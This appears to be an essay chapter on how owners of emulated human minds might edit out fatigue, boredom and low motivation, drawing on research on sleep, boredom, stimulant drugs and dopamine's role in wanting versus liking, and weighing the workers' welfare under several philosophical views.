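An owner might not gain much by removing ordinary daytime fatigue. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. These figures, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes, imply that breaks should take up roughly a tenth of the working day.

Suppose the accountant works for an hour. Her performance falls steadily from 100% to 94%, so it averages 97%, and she then needs a six-minute break. In 66 minutes she does as much as a tireless worker would in 58.2. Removing her fatigue would raise her output by about 13%, since 66 divided by 58.2 is 1.134.

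Instead of editing her, her owner could avoid the breaks by deleting her at the end of each hour and starting a rested copy. Her output would then average 97% of a tireless worker's, so the edit would raise her output by only about 3%.

The gain depends on how long she works without a break. For a session of *T* minutes, her average performance is 1 − 0.0005*T*, and the break takes 0.1*T* minutes.

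| Length of session | Average performance | Break needed | Gain over taking breaks | Gain over restarting a rested copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 98.5% | 3 minutes | 12% | 1.5% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 6 minutes | 13% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 94% | 12 minutes | 17% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 88% | 24 minutes | 25% | 14% |

Hanson's rate of decline, 0.1% a minute, may be too high for some work. Wiehler's participants had one ten-minute lunch break in more than six hours. At Hanson's rate their performance would have fallen by more than a quarter, but their accuracy barely changed. Wiehler measured accuracy at a fixed pace rather than output, so both results could be right for different jobs.

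An owner would gain more from removing an emulated worker's need for sleep than from removing her need for breaks. An accountant who sleeps eight hours in every 24 would have 50% more waking time if she never slept. But the owner can also avoid this lost time by running a rested copy of her instead, as long as nobody needs the copy to remember the previous day.

### Jobs that need yesterday

Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who performs several operations a day and carries nothing over from one to the next. A copy saved after a good night's sleep could replace each tired one between operations, and the surgeon would never need to sleep again.

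Rollback could also work for checking invoices, but not for a three-month audit. An auditor may notice that a director's story has changed since March, or that two suppliers both tend to round their figures, by remembering details that didn't seem worth writing down at the time. Rollback would also be a poor fit for a teacher who gets to know a class, a negotiator who has to win someone's trust, or a scientist who works on one problem for years. People in these jobs become more useful through the experience they gain each day.

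Notes help in intermediate cases, but they take time. If the accountant spends more than six minutes an hour writing notes and reading them after a restart, her owner would do better to give her a break. Owners would therefore have the strongest reason to edit out fatigue in long projects, where they can't easily replace the worker with a rested copy.

A hedonist might think rollback is good for the worker, because no copy works for more than an hour after starting fresh. Hanson also expects emulations to be unusually relaxed about being deleted. A desire theorist, however, would ask whether this accountant wants to remember her day and see a piece of work through. An objective-list theorist would object that she never gets better at her job or closer to her colleagues.

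### What a tireless worker would miss

Someone who never tires never has the pleasure of sitting down after a long day. For a hedonist, this is a loss only if the pleasure outweighs the weariness before it, which it often won't, especially for a worker who gets six minutes of rest for each hour of work. An engineer might also be able to keep the ease of resting without the exhaustion. A desire theorist would worry more about an accountant who still looks forward to a lie-in that no longer refreshes her. Objective lists don't usually include rest itself, but people spend much of it with family or friends.

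Emulations might not need to dream. In *Slow-wave sleep drives sleep-dependent renormalization of synaptic AMPA receptor levels*, Liu, Niethard and colleagues (2024) kept one group of rats awake for six hours and deprived another only of REM sleep, the stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams. In the cortex, a marker of synaptic strength was about 37% higher in the rats kept awake than in rats that had slept normally. In the rats deprived of REM sleep, it was almost the same as after normal sleep. An emulation might therefore be able to reset many of its synapses without REM sleep. However, Chen and colleagues think that REM sleep helps the brain to process emotional memories, so an emulation without it might lose more than dreams. Losing the dreams themselves would have mixed effects on welfare, because some are delightful, some are nightmares, and most are soon forgotten.

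Losing a reason to stop working seems the most serious of these losses. Fatigue gives the accountant a reason to go home that her employer has to take seriously, because her work will suffer if she stays. Without it, he can see the work lost to every evening off, and she has to justify it. She might still get bored or want to see her friends, but neither would make her worse at checking invoices in a way that he had to plan around. He could ask her to work all night unless something, such as the law or her contract, limited her hours. With such a limit, she could spend the extra energy on her own life, and removing her fatigue could benefit her greatly.

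## Boredom and mind-wandering

An emulated accountant who never tires may still find invoices dull. *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues, 2012) defines boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". An engineer could try to remove only the unpleasantness, or the wanting as well, and these two edits would affect the accountant's life very differently.

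Boredom differs from fatigue in that a bored person may have energy to spare and want something better to do, while a tired person wants rest. Experimenters sometimes confuse the two. Mangan (2026) argues in *Operational drift* that the five- to ten-minute attention tests some researchers use to tire people probably only bore them.

Apathy is different again, because an apathetic person doesn't much want to do anything. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) points out that the typical couch potato is apathetic, while bored people are usually restless. Someone who is content with little isn't bored either, such as a holidaymaker reading a detective novel on the beach, who has all the engagement she wanted.

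In Danckert and Elpidorou's model, people expect a certain level of engagement, keep track of how engaged they are, and become bored when the two don't match. An engineer could stop the accountant's boredom by lowering her expectations until working on invoices met them. He could also make her overestimate how engaged she is, or leave her judgement alone and switch off the bad feeling. Her owner would hear no complaints in any of these cases, but only lowering her expectations would make her content with so little engagement.

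### What boredom does

According to Eastwood and colleagues, people are bored when they can't keep their attention on what an activity requires, notice that they can't, and blame their surroundings. If this is right, an accountant who stopped noticing her lapses would no longer be bored, but she would make just as many mistakes.

Westgate and Wilson (2018), in *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, trace boredom to two separate problems. The task may demand too much or too little of a person's attention, or it may serve no goal the person cares about. In ratings from 1,364 people across 14 studies, each problem predicted boredom whether or not the other was present. In one experiment, people who found a ten-minute simulated air-traffic-control task too hard were bored, as were those who found it too easy. In another, a dull task became less boring when doing it earned money for charity.

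Instead of editing the accountant, the owner could give her harder invoices, set her a time limit, or show her what her work achieves. These options might cost him more than changing a number in her brain, but they would make her job better rather than reducing how much it bothers her.

Elpidorou, in *The bored mind is a guiding mind*, argues that boredom is useful because it makes people look for a new goal when their current one stops being satisfying or meaningful. *Boredom at the border of philosophy* explains his view that it is better to be bored at times than to do unworthy things without being bored. An emulated accountant who took the job for a year and was still doing it thirty years later might need this push.

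But boredom may push people towards something different rather than something better. Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment in which people bored by pleasant pictures tended to choose unpleasant ones next. People who are easily bored also often fail to act on their boredom, or settle for poor alternatives. Boredom might therefore lead the accountant to leave a good job as well as a bad one.

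### The electric shock experiments

Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just Think*, left people alone in an empty room with only their thoughts for entertainment. Some enjoyed it, but many disliked it, and some gave themselves electric shocks, even though they had felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid another.

Boredom may not have been the reason people pressed the button. The shock was the only other thing on offer, so they may have been curious or wanted to escape upsetting thoughts. Later experiments tested this by making some people bored and others sad, and the bored ones shocked themselves more often. In an experiment by Havermans and colleagues (2015), people watched the same 85-second clip of indoor tennis repeatedly for an hour. More than 90% of them shocked themselves, 22 times on average. This is good evidence that boredom can make people choose pain, although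 few jobs are that monotonous.

In another study that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, one group sat in an empty room and another sat in a room with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, but wasn't allowed to touch them. The second group reported more boredom. This fits the opportunity-cost model, in which a task feels worse when there is something better to do, though Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that the puzzle may simply have raised people's expectations. Either way, an owner might make an emulated worker less bored by keeping more appealing activities out of her sight. She would be less unhappy partly because she had less to compare her work with.

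### Mind-wandering and mood

Bored people's attention often drifts to thoughts unrelated to the task. Danckert and Elpidorou cite a study in which people repeatedly rated their boredom during a long attention test. Their boredom at the start didn't predict early mistakes. After the first block of trials, lapses in attention seemed to lead to boredom, and boredom also predicted later lapses. An edit that removed either boredom or lapses might therefore reduce the other, but an emulated accountant could still daydream without being bored.

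Little research has examined the connection between boredom and mind-wandering. *Mind wandering as an exploratory response to boredom* reports that a database search in March 2022 found about 6,000 entries on boredom and 1,500 on mind-wandering, but only 27 on both.

Research on humans bears on whether an emulation would be happier if its mind never wandered. In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to ask people at random moments what they were doing, what they were thinking about and how they felt. On average, people were less happy when their minds wandered. This was mainly true of neutral and unpleasant thoughts, while people with pleasant thoughts were about as happy as when they concentrated.

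Killingsworth and Gilbert also concluded from the order of events that mind-wandering generally caused the unhappiness. Poerio and colleagues (2013), in *Mind-wandering and negative mood*, found instead that sadness tended to come before mind-wandering, and that people felt worse afterwards only if their thoughts had been negative. If so, holding a sad accountant's attention on her invoices might spare her some gloomy thoughts but would not remove the reason for them. She would also lose her pleasant daydreams, which may be the best part of a dull afternoon.

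### Does a wandering mind have better ideas?

*The meaning of boredom* suggests that boredom and mind-wandering can lead to inspiration and new ideas. The best-known evidence comes from Baird and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*. They asked people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, then tested them again on some of the same objects. People who did an easy task between the tests, which left their minds free to wander, improved more than those who did a demanding task, rested or had no break.

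The experiment changed the task people did in the break rather than directly changing their mind-wandering, so something else about the easy task might have helped. Murray and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect in *What Are the Benefits of Mind Wandering to Creativity?* and found no benefit.

An owner therefore can't assume that removing mind-wandering would lead to fewer good ideas. He can't rule it out either, because listing uses for a brick over a few minutes is not much like working on a scientific problem for years. Having fewer ideas would matter little for an emulation that checks invoices.

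### Removing only the bad feeling

In the University of Louisville's *Philosophy of the blasé*, Elpidorou says that boredom makes us act both because it feels bad and because it involves a desire to do something else. An engineer might be able to remove the bad feeling from an emulated mind and leave the desire. An accountant edited this way would still want to put down the invoices after a few hours, but she wouldn't suffer if she had to continue.

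*Against Against Boredom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical mind whose feelings depend on how fast its situation is improving, plus a constant. When nothing is improving, its feelings depend only on the constant. Humans suffer from boredom, so our constant is presumably negative. If the constant were positive, the same mind would feel endless bliss.

Raising the constant might or might not affect the desire for variety. Suppose the accountant gets 6 points of interest from her first hour of invoices, 5 from the second, and so on down to 0, and that her constant is −2.5. Her work starts to feel unpleasant in the fifth hour, when her total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. If she changes tasks whenever she feels bad, she will switch in that hour.

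A colleague with the same constant instead compares the invoices with another task, which always offers 2.5 points of interest. She also switches tasks in the fifth hour, when the invoices offer only 2, so nobody could tell the two women apart by watching them. If an engineer then raises both constants to 0, the colleague will still switch in the fifth hour, because the edit improves both tasks equally. But the accountant will check invoices forever, because the work will never feel worse than neutral to her.

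The Lego study suggests that people compare what they are doing with the alternatives. The shock experiments suggest that a bad enough feeling will also make people try almost anything. Removing boredom would therefore probably weaken the desire for variety without eliminating it. But these experiments only varied how bored people were, and none removed the capacity for boredom.

A hedonist would welcome the edit if it left the accountant's other pleasures intact. A desire theorist would ask whether she could act on her desire for a change. If her owner kept her at the invoices, that desire would still go unmet, and she would no longer look unhappy about it, though she could tell him what she wanted if he asked.

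This edit may not be very profitable for the owner, since a worker who still wants to do something else may do it. For routine work, the owner would prefer a worker who didn't want to do anything else.

### Removing the drive for variety

An accountant without any drive for variety could check invoices for years and never wish for a change. This would suit the owner as long as the work stayed the same, but she might be slow to notice a better method or a new kind of fraud. Danckert and Elpidorou make a similar point about robots. They think robots that could get bored would work less efficiently but learn more independently.

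Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, thinks losing boredom altogether could ruin the future. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with almost every human value except the desire not to keep doing the same thing. Such a mind might spend eternity "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again".

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind doesn't have to get bored eventually, because it needs to try new things only for a while to find out what is best. For example, someone who will eat in the same town a thousand times and cares only about the food should try a number of restaurants early on, when a good discovery will improve many later meals, and then keep going back to the best one. Boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want variety even when there is nothing useful left to find.

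Hanson doubted that people want novelty as much as Yudkowsky thinks. He said many seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly as a sign of status. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether such people eat the same food every day or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. Both could be right, since a person may want variety at dinner but not in her career. An engineer who removed only the accountant's desire for variety at work would be making a much milder change than the one Yudkowsky describes.

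The main reply to Yudkowsky is that repetition need not be bad for someone who doesn't mind it. We recoil from his example partly because we imagine being bored, but the mind in it can't get bored. If the experience is wonderful for that mind the first time, it is hard to see what makes it worse the millionth time. A hedonist can add up the pleasure, and a desire theorist can point out that the mind has no unmet desire for anything else.

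Emulations make this reply more persuasive in one respect. An accountant whose owner restarts her from the same saved state every hour repeats much the same hour, yet each copy finds the invoices as fresh as the last one did, even though nobody has edited her capacity for boredom. If each hour is good for the copy who lives it, the number of earlier copies doesn't seem to make it bad. But restarting her isn't quite the same as editing her, because the edited accountant remembers the other hours and carries on anyway.

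Yudkowsky could accept that the edited emulation doesn't mind the monotony and still deny that this settles whether she is well off. He thinks we value variety for its own sake, and the edit removes what would have made her object to losing it. An objective-list theorist could add that she learns nothing new and makes no new friends, so her contentment doesn't show that her life is going well.

A hedonist also has a reason to be careful about removing boredom. Yudkowsky's imaginary mind repeats the best experience it could find, whereas the accountant would repeat whatever was profitable. If she found checking invoices mildly pleasant, she might never discover that she would have loved teaching. *Against Against Boredom* includes one contributor's objection that removing boredom would improve our feelings rather than our well-being. That contributor would prefer to fill the world with interesting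 things.

The accountant would find it hard to discover this loss herself. She could remember being bored, and might be glad it had stopped. She would be unlikely to try teaching to see whether she was missing anything, because she would no longer have the restlessness that might once have made her try.

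## Focus and what stimulant drugs show

An owner who can't stop an emulated accountant's mind from wandering might try to strengthen the accountant's focus instead. Students and office workers already take prescription drugs in the hope of focusing better and getting more done. These drugs include methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine, which doctors prescribe mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which they prescribe mainly for people who are too sleepy during the day.

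Poor focus can have several causes. If the accountant is half asleep, she lacks arousal. If she is wide awake but keeps listening to a conversation across the room, she has a problem with attention. She may be able to concentrate but unwilling to make the effort. Or she may work hard but use a poor method, which is a problem with the quality of her thinking. An owner who only counted finished invoices couldn't tell which of these was slowing her work.

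All three drugs increase dopamine activity. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters that clear dopamine after a neuron releases it, and blocks noradrenaline transporters more weakly. Amphetamine also makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil blocks dopamine transporters too, but it affects several other chemicals, and researchers understand it less well. In an emulation, an engineer could imitate methylphenidate by lowering the number that sets how fast the transporters work.

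### Do the drugs act on attention?

Stimulants are the usual treatment for ADHD, but *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that they act on the brain's attention systems. The study used resting brain scans of American children aged 8 to 11. Of the 5,795 children with good enough data, 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. Their scans differed from the other children's in networks that reflect how awake a person is and in networks that help people judge what is worth pursuing. The networks that direct attention showed no significant difference, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting one.

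Stimulants seemed to have much the same effect as more sleep. Children who slept too little tended to get worse grades, but those who took a stimulant did as well as rested children who took none. Rested children without ADHD got no better grades or test scores on stimulants, though the drugs sped up reactions by about a tenth of a second.

These children were not randomly assigned to take stimulants, so they may have differed from the others in many ways. Two findings make it more likely that the drugs explain the differences in their scans. Another 76 children who had a prescription but skipped their dose that morning had scans like those of unmedicated children. Five healthy adults also showed the same main changes after taking 40 mg of methylphenidate. In a randomised trial with 27 children who had ADHD, *Methylphenidate Enhances Spontaneous Fluctuations in Reward and Cognitive Control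 Networks* also reports changes in brain areas involved in reward and importance.

A drug could still help someone pay attention without changing the attention networks. Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull tasks, such as maths homework, seem more important, so children switch away from them less often. Other studies do find an effect on the networks that control thought. *Methylphenidate Promotes a Frontoparietal-Dominant Brain State Improving Cognitive Performance* describes a randomised trial in which the drug made one of these networks more dominant, which was associated with better performance. Stimulants may therefore have some effect on attention itself, but their effects on wakefulness and motivation are better established.

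Dopamine might be the wrong target for an engineer who wanted to change attention alone. Orsini, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Functional imaging of time on task*, scanned 415 people pressing buttons for money in blocks of about 15 seconds. As each block went on, activity rose in a region that supplies the cortex with acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, and it rose more when the reward was larger. The nucleus accumbens, which responds to reward, showed no significant extra rise of this kind. Orsini and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine helps people stay on a task while a separate system tracks what the task is worth. Their scans didn't measure acetylcholine, so an editor could treat this only as a lead.

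### Making effort seem worthwhile

*Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort by Biasing the Benefits Versus Costs* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-supported account of what stimulants do to motivation. The researchers studied how 50 adults decided whether a reward was worth the mental effort of earning it. Methylphenidate made people more willing to do demanding work. By tracking where people looked while deciding, the researchers also found that the drug increased the influence of the benefits on their choice.

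Suppose, as a simple model, that the accountant checks an odd invoice thoroughly only if *b* × benefit − *c* × effort is above zero, where *b* and *c* are the weights her brain gives to each. The check is worth 10 points to her and takes 12 points of effort. With both weights at 1, the total is −2, so she skips it. If an engineer raises *b* to 1.3, the total becomes 13 − 12 = 1, and she does the check. Lowering *c* to 0.75 instead gives 10 − 9 = 1, with the same result.

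These edits would look the same to her owner but might feel different to her. Lowering the weight on cost could make the effort bother her less, while raising the weight on benefit could leave the effort just as unpleasant but make her accept it for the sake of the result. A hedonist would prefer the edit that makes the effort less unpleasant.

It isn't clear whether dopamine changes the weight people give to benefits or to effort. Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, argue that dopamine mainly represents future reward and is less sensitive to the effort required, which fits the finding about benefits. But *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* reports that methylphenidate also made people less sensitive to effort when they learned which choices were most rewarding.

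The same dose also affects people differently. In Westbrook's study, methylphenidate increased motivation more in people whose brains made less dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. Sulpiride did too, even though it blocks one type of dopamine receptor. An engineer who knew only that dopamine promotes effort would probably not have guessed that sulpiride would help.

### The more interesting sums

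Stimulants can change how a task seems as well as how hard people try. Volkow, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence That Methylphenidate Enhances the Saliency of a Mathematical Task*, gave 16 healthy adults either 20 mg of methylphenidate or a placebo on different occasions, without telling them which. The participants then either solved maths problems for money or looked at pictures of scenery without pay. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the maths 8.9 for interest after the drug and 6.9 after the placebo. They also found it more exciting and motivating, and less tiresome, after the drug. They rated their boredom 1.9 after the drug and 2.8 after the placebo, but this difference could have been due to chance.

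The researchers also estimated dopamine levels from brain scans. They detected a rise when people did the maths on the drug, but not when people took the drug and viewed the scenery or did the maths on a placebo. People whose dopamine rose more tended to report a larger increase in interest. The researchers think the drug makes a task stand out by amplifying the small bursts of dopamine it produces.

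The drug may have made the money more attractive rather than the maths, since participants were paid only for the maths, not for the scenery. This distinction matters less to an emulation's owner than to a psychologist, because an emulated worker's job could also come with rewards. But the participants hardly found the maths boring to begin with, so we can't assume that the same change would relieve the boredom of an accountant in her tenth year of processing invoices.

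### More effort, worse thinking

Willingness to work is only useful if the work is good. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested this with the knapsack problem, a puzzle in which people see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and have to choose the most valuable set that a bag can carry.

An accountant faces the same kind of problem when she plans an audit with ten hours to spend on three suppliers. Checking supplier A takes six hours and should uncover £660 of errors. Suppliers B and C take five hours each and should uncover £500 each. A offers the most per hour, but if she starts there she has no time for B or C. The best plan is to check B and C, which should uncover £1,000. To see this she has to give up the obvious first choice, and spending longer on plans that start with A won't help her.

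The study involved 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Each came in four times, at least a week apart, and each time took a single dose of one of the three drugs or a placebo. Neither they nor the researchers knew which it was. Ninety minutes after the dose, they started on eight problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt.

| Drug | Dose | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt |
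|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 30 mg | 29.1 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine) | 15 mg | 18.8 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil | 200 mg | 9.1 seconds (could be chance) | 1.9 (could be chance) |

A move meant putting an item in the bag or taking one out. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Despite the extra effort, they found the best solution about half the time with or without a drug, and their bags were worth slightly less on average when they had taken one.

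Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort by the value people gained per move, which fell on all three drugs. But this measure also falls when someone keeps searching without finding anything better. Someone who reaches 95% of the best possible value in ten moves gains 9.5 percentage points per move. If she then tries seven more moves without improving, her score drops to about 5.6, although she hasn't thought any less clearly. Later moves can't affect the first full bag that people put together, however, and on the drugs this bag had fewer items in common with the best solution. People on the drugs seem to have started less systematically as well as searched for longer.

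People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on a drug, and people below average on placebo tended to rise above it. If an owner copies an unusually capable accountant, an edit that would help her less able colleagues might therefore make her worse at her job.

Kay and colleagues note that performance in earlier experiments rose and then fell as stimulant effects increased, and that people who started low improved the most. *Methylphenidate Decreased the Amount of Glucose Needed by the Brain* offers a possible reason. In 23 healthy people doing maths, the drug reduced the energy the brain used, perhaps by quietening activity unrelated to the task. That could help someone who is distracted but harm someone who is already well focused.

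Results from chess are more encouraging. In a 2017 trial, Franke and colleagues gave tournament players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo. Players on the drugs took longer over their moves and lost more games by running out of time, so they gained no clear advantage overall. But when the researchers adjusted for those losses, players on methylphenidate and modafinil did better than players on placebo. Extra thinking time seems to have helped people with years of practice at using it, and it may help an experienced accountant too.

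The average benefits of these drugs are modest across many kinds of test. A 2020 meta-analysis of trials in healthy adults, by Roberts and colleagues, found small improvements from modafinil and methylphenidate and no clear overall improvement from amphetamine. The effects also vary with the ability tested. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an earlier review that found methylphenidate had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or planning.

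### Feeling sharper than you are

People on stimulants may be poor judges of how well they are working. In 2013, Ilieva, Boland and Farah gave healthy people amphetamine and a placebo on different days. The drug did little for their test results, but they believed it had improved their performance. Kay and colleagues likewise say that people who already perform well often gain nothing from stimulants, or get worse, and mistakenly think they have improved.

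Volkow's experiment suggests how an edited mind could come to overrate its work. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of the sums so that everyone would get about 80% of them right. This meant people could not get much better at the work on the stimulant, but they still found it more exciting and motivating. An edited accountant who judges her accuracy by her enthusiasm will think her work is more accurate than it is.

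Her owner could check her errors against those of an unedited copy. That would be easy for invoices, where somebody can look up the right answer. For a long audit or research project, nobody might know the right answer for months, and she and her owner might both rely on her impression that the work was going well.

### What an edit could do that a drug can't

An edit could act on one part of the brain without affecting the body. Bowman's team excluded volunteers with heart conditions or high blood pressure, a precaution that wouldn't be necessary for an emulated mind.

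An engineer could also find the best setting for each mind. Manza, Tomasi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis for individual differences in the attention-enhancing effects of methylphenidate*, gave healthy adults 60 mg of the drug and found that the size of the rise in dopamine didn't predict whose attention improved. The balance between two types of dopamine receptor predicted this better. The engineer could measure that balance directly in an emulation or try out many settings on copies. A setting that suited one accountant should suit every new copy of her.

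Greater precision wouldn't remove every unwanted effect. Dopamine in the striatum affects working memory and learning as well as effort, so an engineer who changed it only there would still change several abilities together. And if the accountant's performance follows an upside-down U as dopamine rises, a faithful model of her brain will have the same curve. If she is already near the top, either raising or lowering dopamine will make her perform worse.

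Some of the downside might come from the nature of persistence rather than from brain chemistry. In any given situation, an edit can't make an accountant both more likely to stay with a task and more likely to leave it. If it makes her current task seem more important, she will be slower to drop an approach that isn't working, or to look up when a colleague mentions a fraud in another department. A better edit might make her persist only when persistence helps, but she would then need good judgement about when it does.

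People on the drugs in Bowman's study moved items around more randomly, but persistence doesn't require such untidy thinking. It may be a side effect of raising dopamine and noradrenaline throughout the brain. A narrower edit might avoid it, though nobody has shown that it would.

An owner of emulated minds also has less need of stimulants than an employer of humans does. If much of the drugs' benefit comes from making tired people function as though they had slept, he can get that benefit by running a rested copy. But rest wouldn't make the copy more willing to do dull work, so he would have the strongest reason to edit for that willingness.

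### Does she enjoy it more?

These studies measured very little about how people felt. Bowman's team recorded time, moves and the value of the bags, but didn't report whether people enjoyed the puzzles. Kay's team used grades, test scores and brain scans. Volkow's participants rated the maths as more interesting and exciting, but nobody asked them how happy they were, and a person can be strongly drawn to something without getting much pleasure from it.

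*Enhancement stimulants* describes a more direct test by Wardle and de Wit, who gave healthy people amphetamine and showed them photographs. The drug increased their reported enjoyment of all the pictures, and sensors on their faces recorded less frowning and more smiling at the pleasant ones. So amphetamine can apparently increase pleasure as well as drive, at least for a few hours and for photographs. The experiment did not test what would happen to someone who felt this way about her work for thirty years.

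A hedonist could consider the edit an improvement if it made the accountant's dull days absorbing and didn't affect her evenings. But the scans in Volkow's experiment showed that dopamine rose while people did paid work and not while they looked at scenery. An edit that worked the same way might make invoices more compelling but not a walk or a quiet dinner, which could then seem dull next to her job. A desire theorist would find her more eager to do what she was already doing, while an objective-list theorist would ask whether she still saw her friends.

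If nobody told the accountant about the edit, she might not notice that she had changed and could reasonably conclude that the invoices had become more interesting.

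## Wanting and liking

A worker can feel a stronger pull to process invoices without enjoying the work more. Psychologists use "wanting", or incentive salience, for the pull of a reward or its cue on behaviour, and "liking" for the pleasure of receiving the reward. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Kent Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues thought the two always went together until the late 1980s, when experiments on rats convinced them otherwise.

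Wanting also differs from learning. An accountant may have learned that finishing an audit earns a bonus, yet feel no urge to work on it when she is ill. Wanting also differs from considered desire, which is what a person would choose on reflection. A smoker who has decided to quit may still feel an urge to reach for an open packet.

### Sugar and dopamine

Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do rats. Researchers can therefore use these reactions to estimate how much a rat likes a taste, without making the rat work for it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum to a toxin. The rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did.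 They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that doesn't act on dopamine could make them like a sweet taste more.

Other researchers tried the reverse. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with only 10% of the usual dopamine transporters, the proteins that methylphenidate blocks. They had 70% more dopamine in their synapses. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner than ordinary mice, learned in fewer trials, paused less and were harder to distract. An employer would welcome similar changes in a worker. But the mutant mice showed no more signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar than ordinary mice did.

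These mice had extra dopamine while they were learning the task, so they might have learned it better. In *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006), researchers trained mice before raising their dopamine, and the mice still did more to earn rewards. That experiment is closer to editing an emulated accountant who already knows her job. Animals can also learn about a reward without dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain* reports that mice unable to make dopamine learned where to find food in a maze if they were given caffeine first, but showed what they had learned only when a drug restored their dopamine.

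Liking seems to depend on much smaller parts of the brain than wanting does. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. Opioids, which include morphine and similar chemicals made by the brain, increase liking when they act there. *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) contrasts these small, fragile systems with the large, robust ones behind wanting. If this contrast is right, an engineer who changes settings blindly and keeps whatever raises output is more likely to change wanting than liking.

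Licking the lips is very different from enjoying a job, and a rat might do it without feeling anything. Studies of people help because people can say what they feel. Parkinson's patients, whose brains have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about seeking them out. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* adds that drugs which block dopamine receptors reduced how much people wanted cocaine or heroin, but not how much they liked it.

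Some researchers dispute dopamine's role. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, changing an animal's dopamine doesn't alter which food it prefers when getting food takes no effort, but more dopamine makes it work harder for a preferred food. Dopamine may therefore make effort less of a deterrent, a possibility the stimulant studies also left open. Neither account gives an owner a reason to expect extra pleasure.

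*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that when the two diverge, the cause is often artificial interference with dopamine. That is reassuring about ordinary life, but a productivity edit is also an artificial interference, so it could cause the same divergence.

### Putting a number on the pull

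Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the idea into mathematics. In standard models of learning, a cue comes to have a value *V*, which is the total reward the animal expects to follow it, with later rewards counting for less. *V* changes only when the animal has new experiences of the reward. Zhang and colleagues add a factor κ (kappa), which depends on the animal's present state. In its simplest form, the model is:

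pull of a cue = κ × *V*

When κ is 1, the pull equals the learned value. Hunger or amphetamine can raise κ above 1, and a full stomach can lower it below 1. Because κ acts on what the animal has already learned, the pull can change immediately.

To test this, the researchers taught rats that one cue, then a second, came before sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first cue, the earliest sign of the sugar. After doses of amphetamine, their response shifted towards the second cue, which came just before the sugar and drew the rats most strongly to the dish. Their response to the sugar itself didn't change. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cue after the doses, before they could have learned that anything was different.

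Suppose an emulated accountant's liking is 2 for an hour of work and 5 for an hour of rest, and she has learned these values correctly. Without any editing, she rests whenever she has the choice. If an engineer sets κ to 3 for work cues only, her wanting for work rises to 3 × 2 = 6, while her wanting for rest stays at 5. She now chooses work every time, although she enjoys each hour of it 3 units less than an hour of rest.

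| Edit | Pull of work | Pull of rest | She chooses | She enjoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | Rest | 5 |
| κ = 3 for work cues only | 6 | 5 | Work | 2 |
| κ = 3 for everything | 6 | 15 | Rest | 5 |
| Liking for work raised to 6 | 6 | 5 | Work | 6 |

Raising κ for every reward gains the owner nothing in this example, so he has to raise it specifically for work. Zhang and colleagues think κ is usually specific to one kind of reward, which is why hungry animals mostly want food, but that raising it for one kind can also increase wanting for others. Some people addicted to cocaine, for example, also become hypersexual.

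The pull also depends on the cue being present. In rats given amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, a cue for sugar set off a burst of lever-pressing that faded when the cue stopped after about 30 seconds. Between cues, the rats pressed no more than usual. An edited accountant might therefore feel little urge to work while out for a walk, but find it hard to leave her desk once she saw an unopened invoice. An owner could exploit this by keeping invoices where she would often see them.

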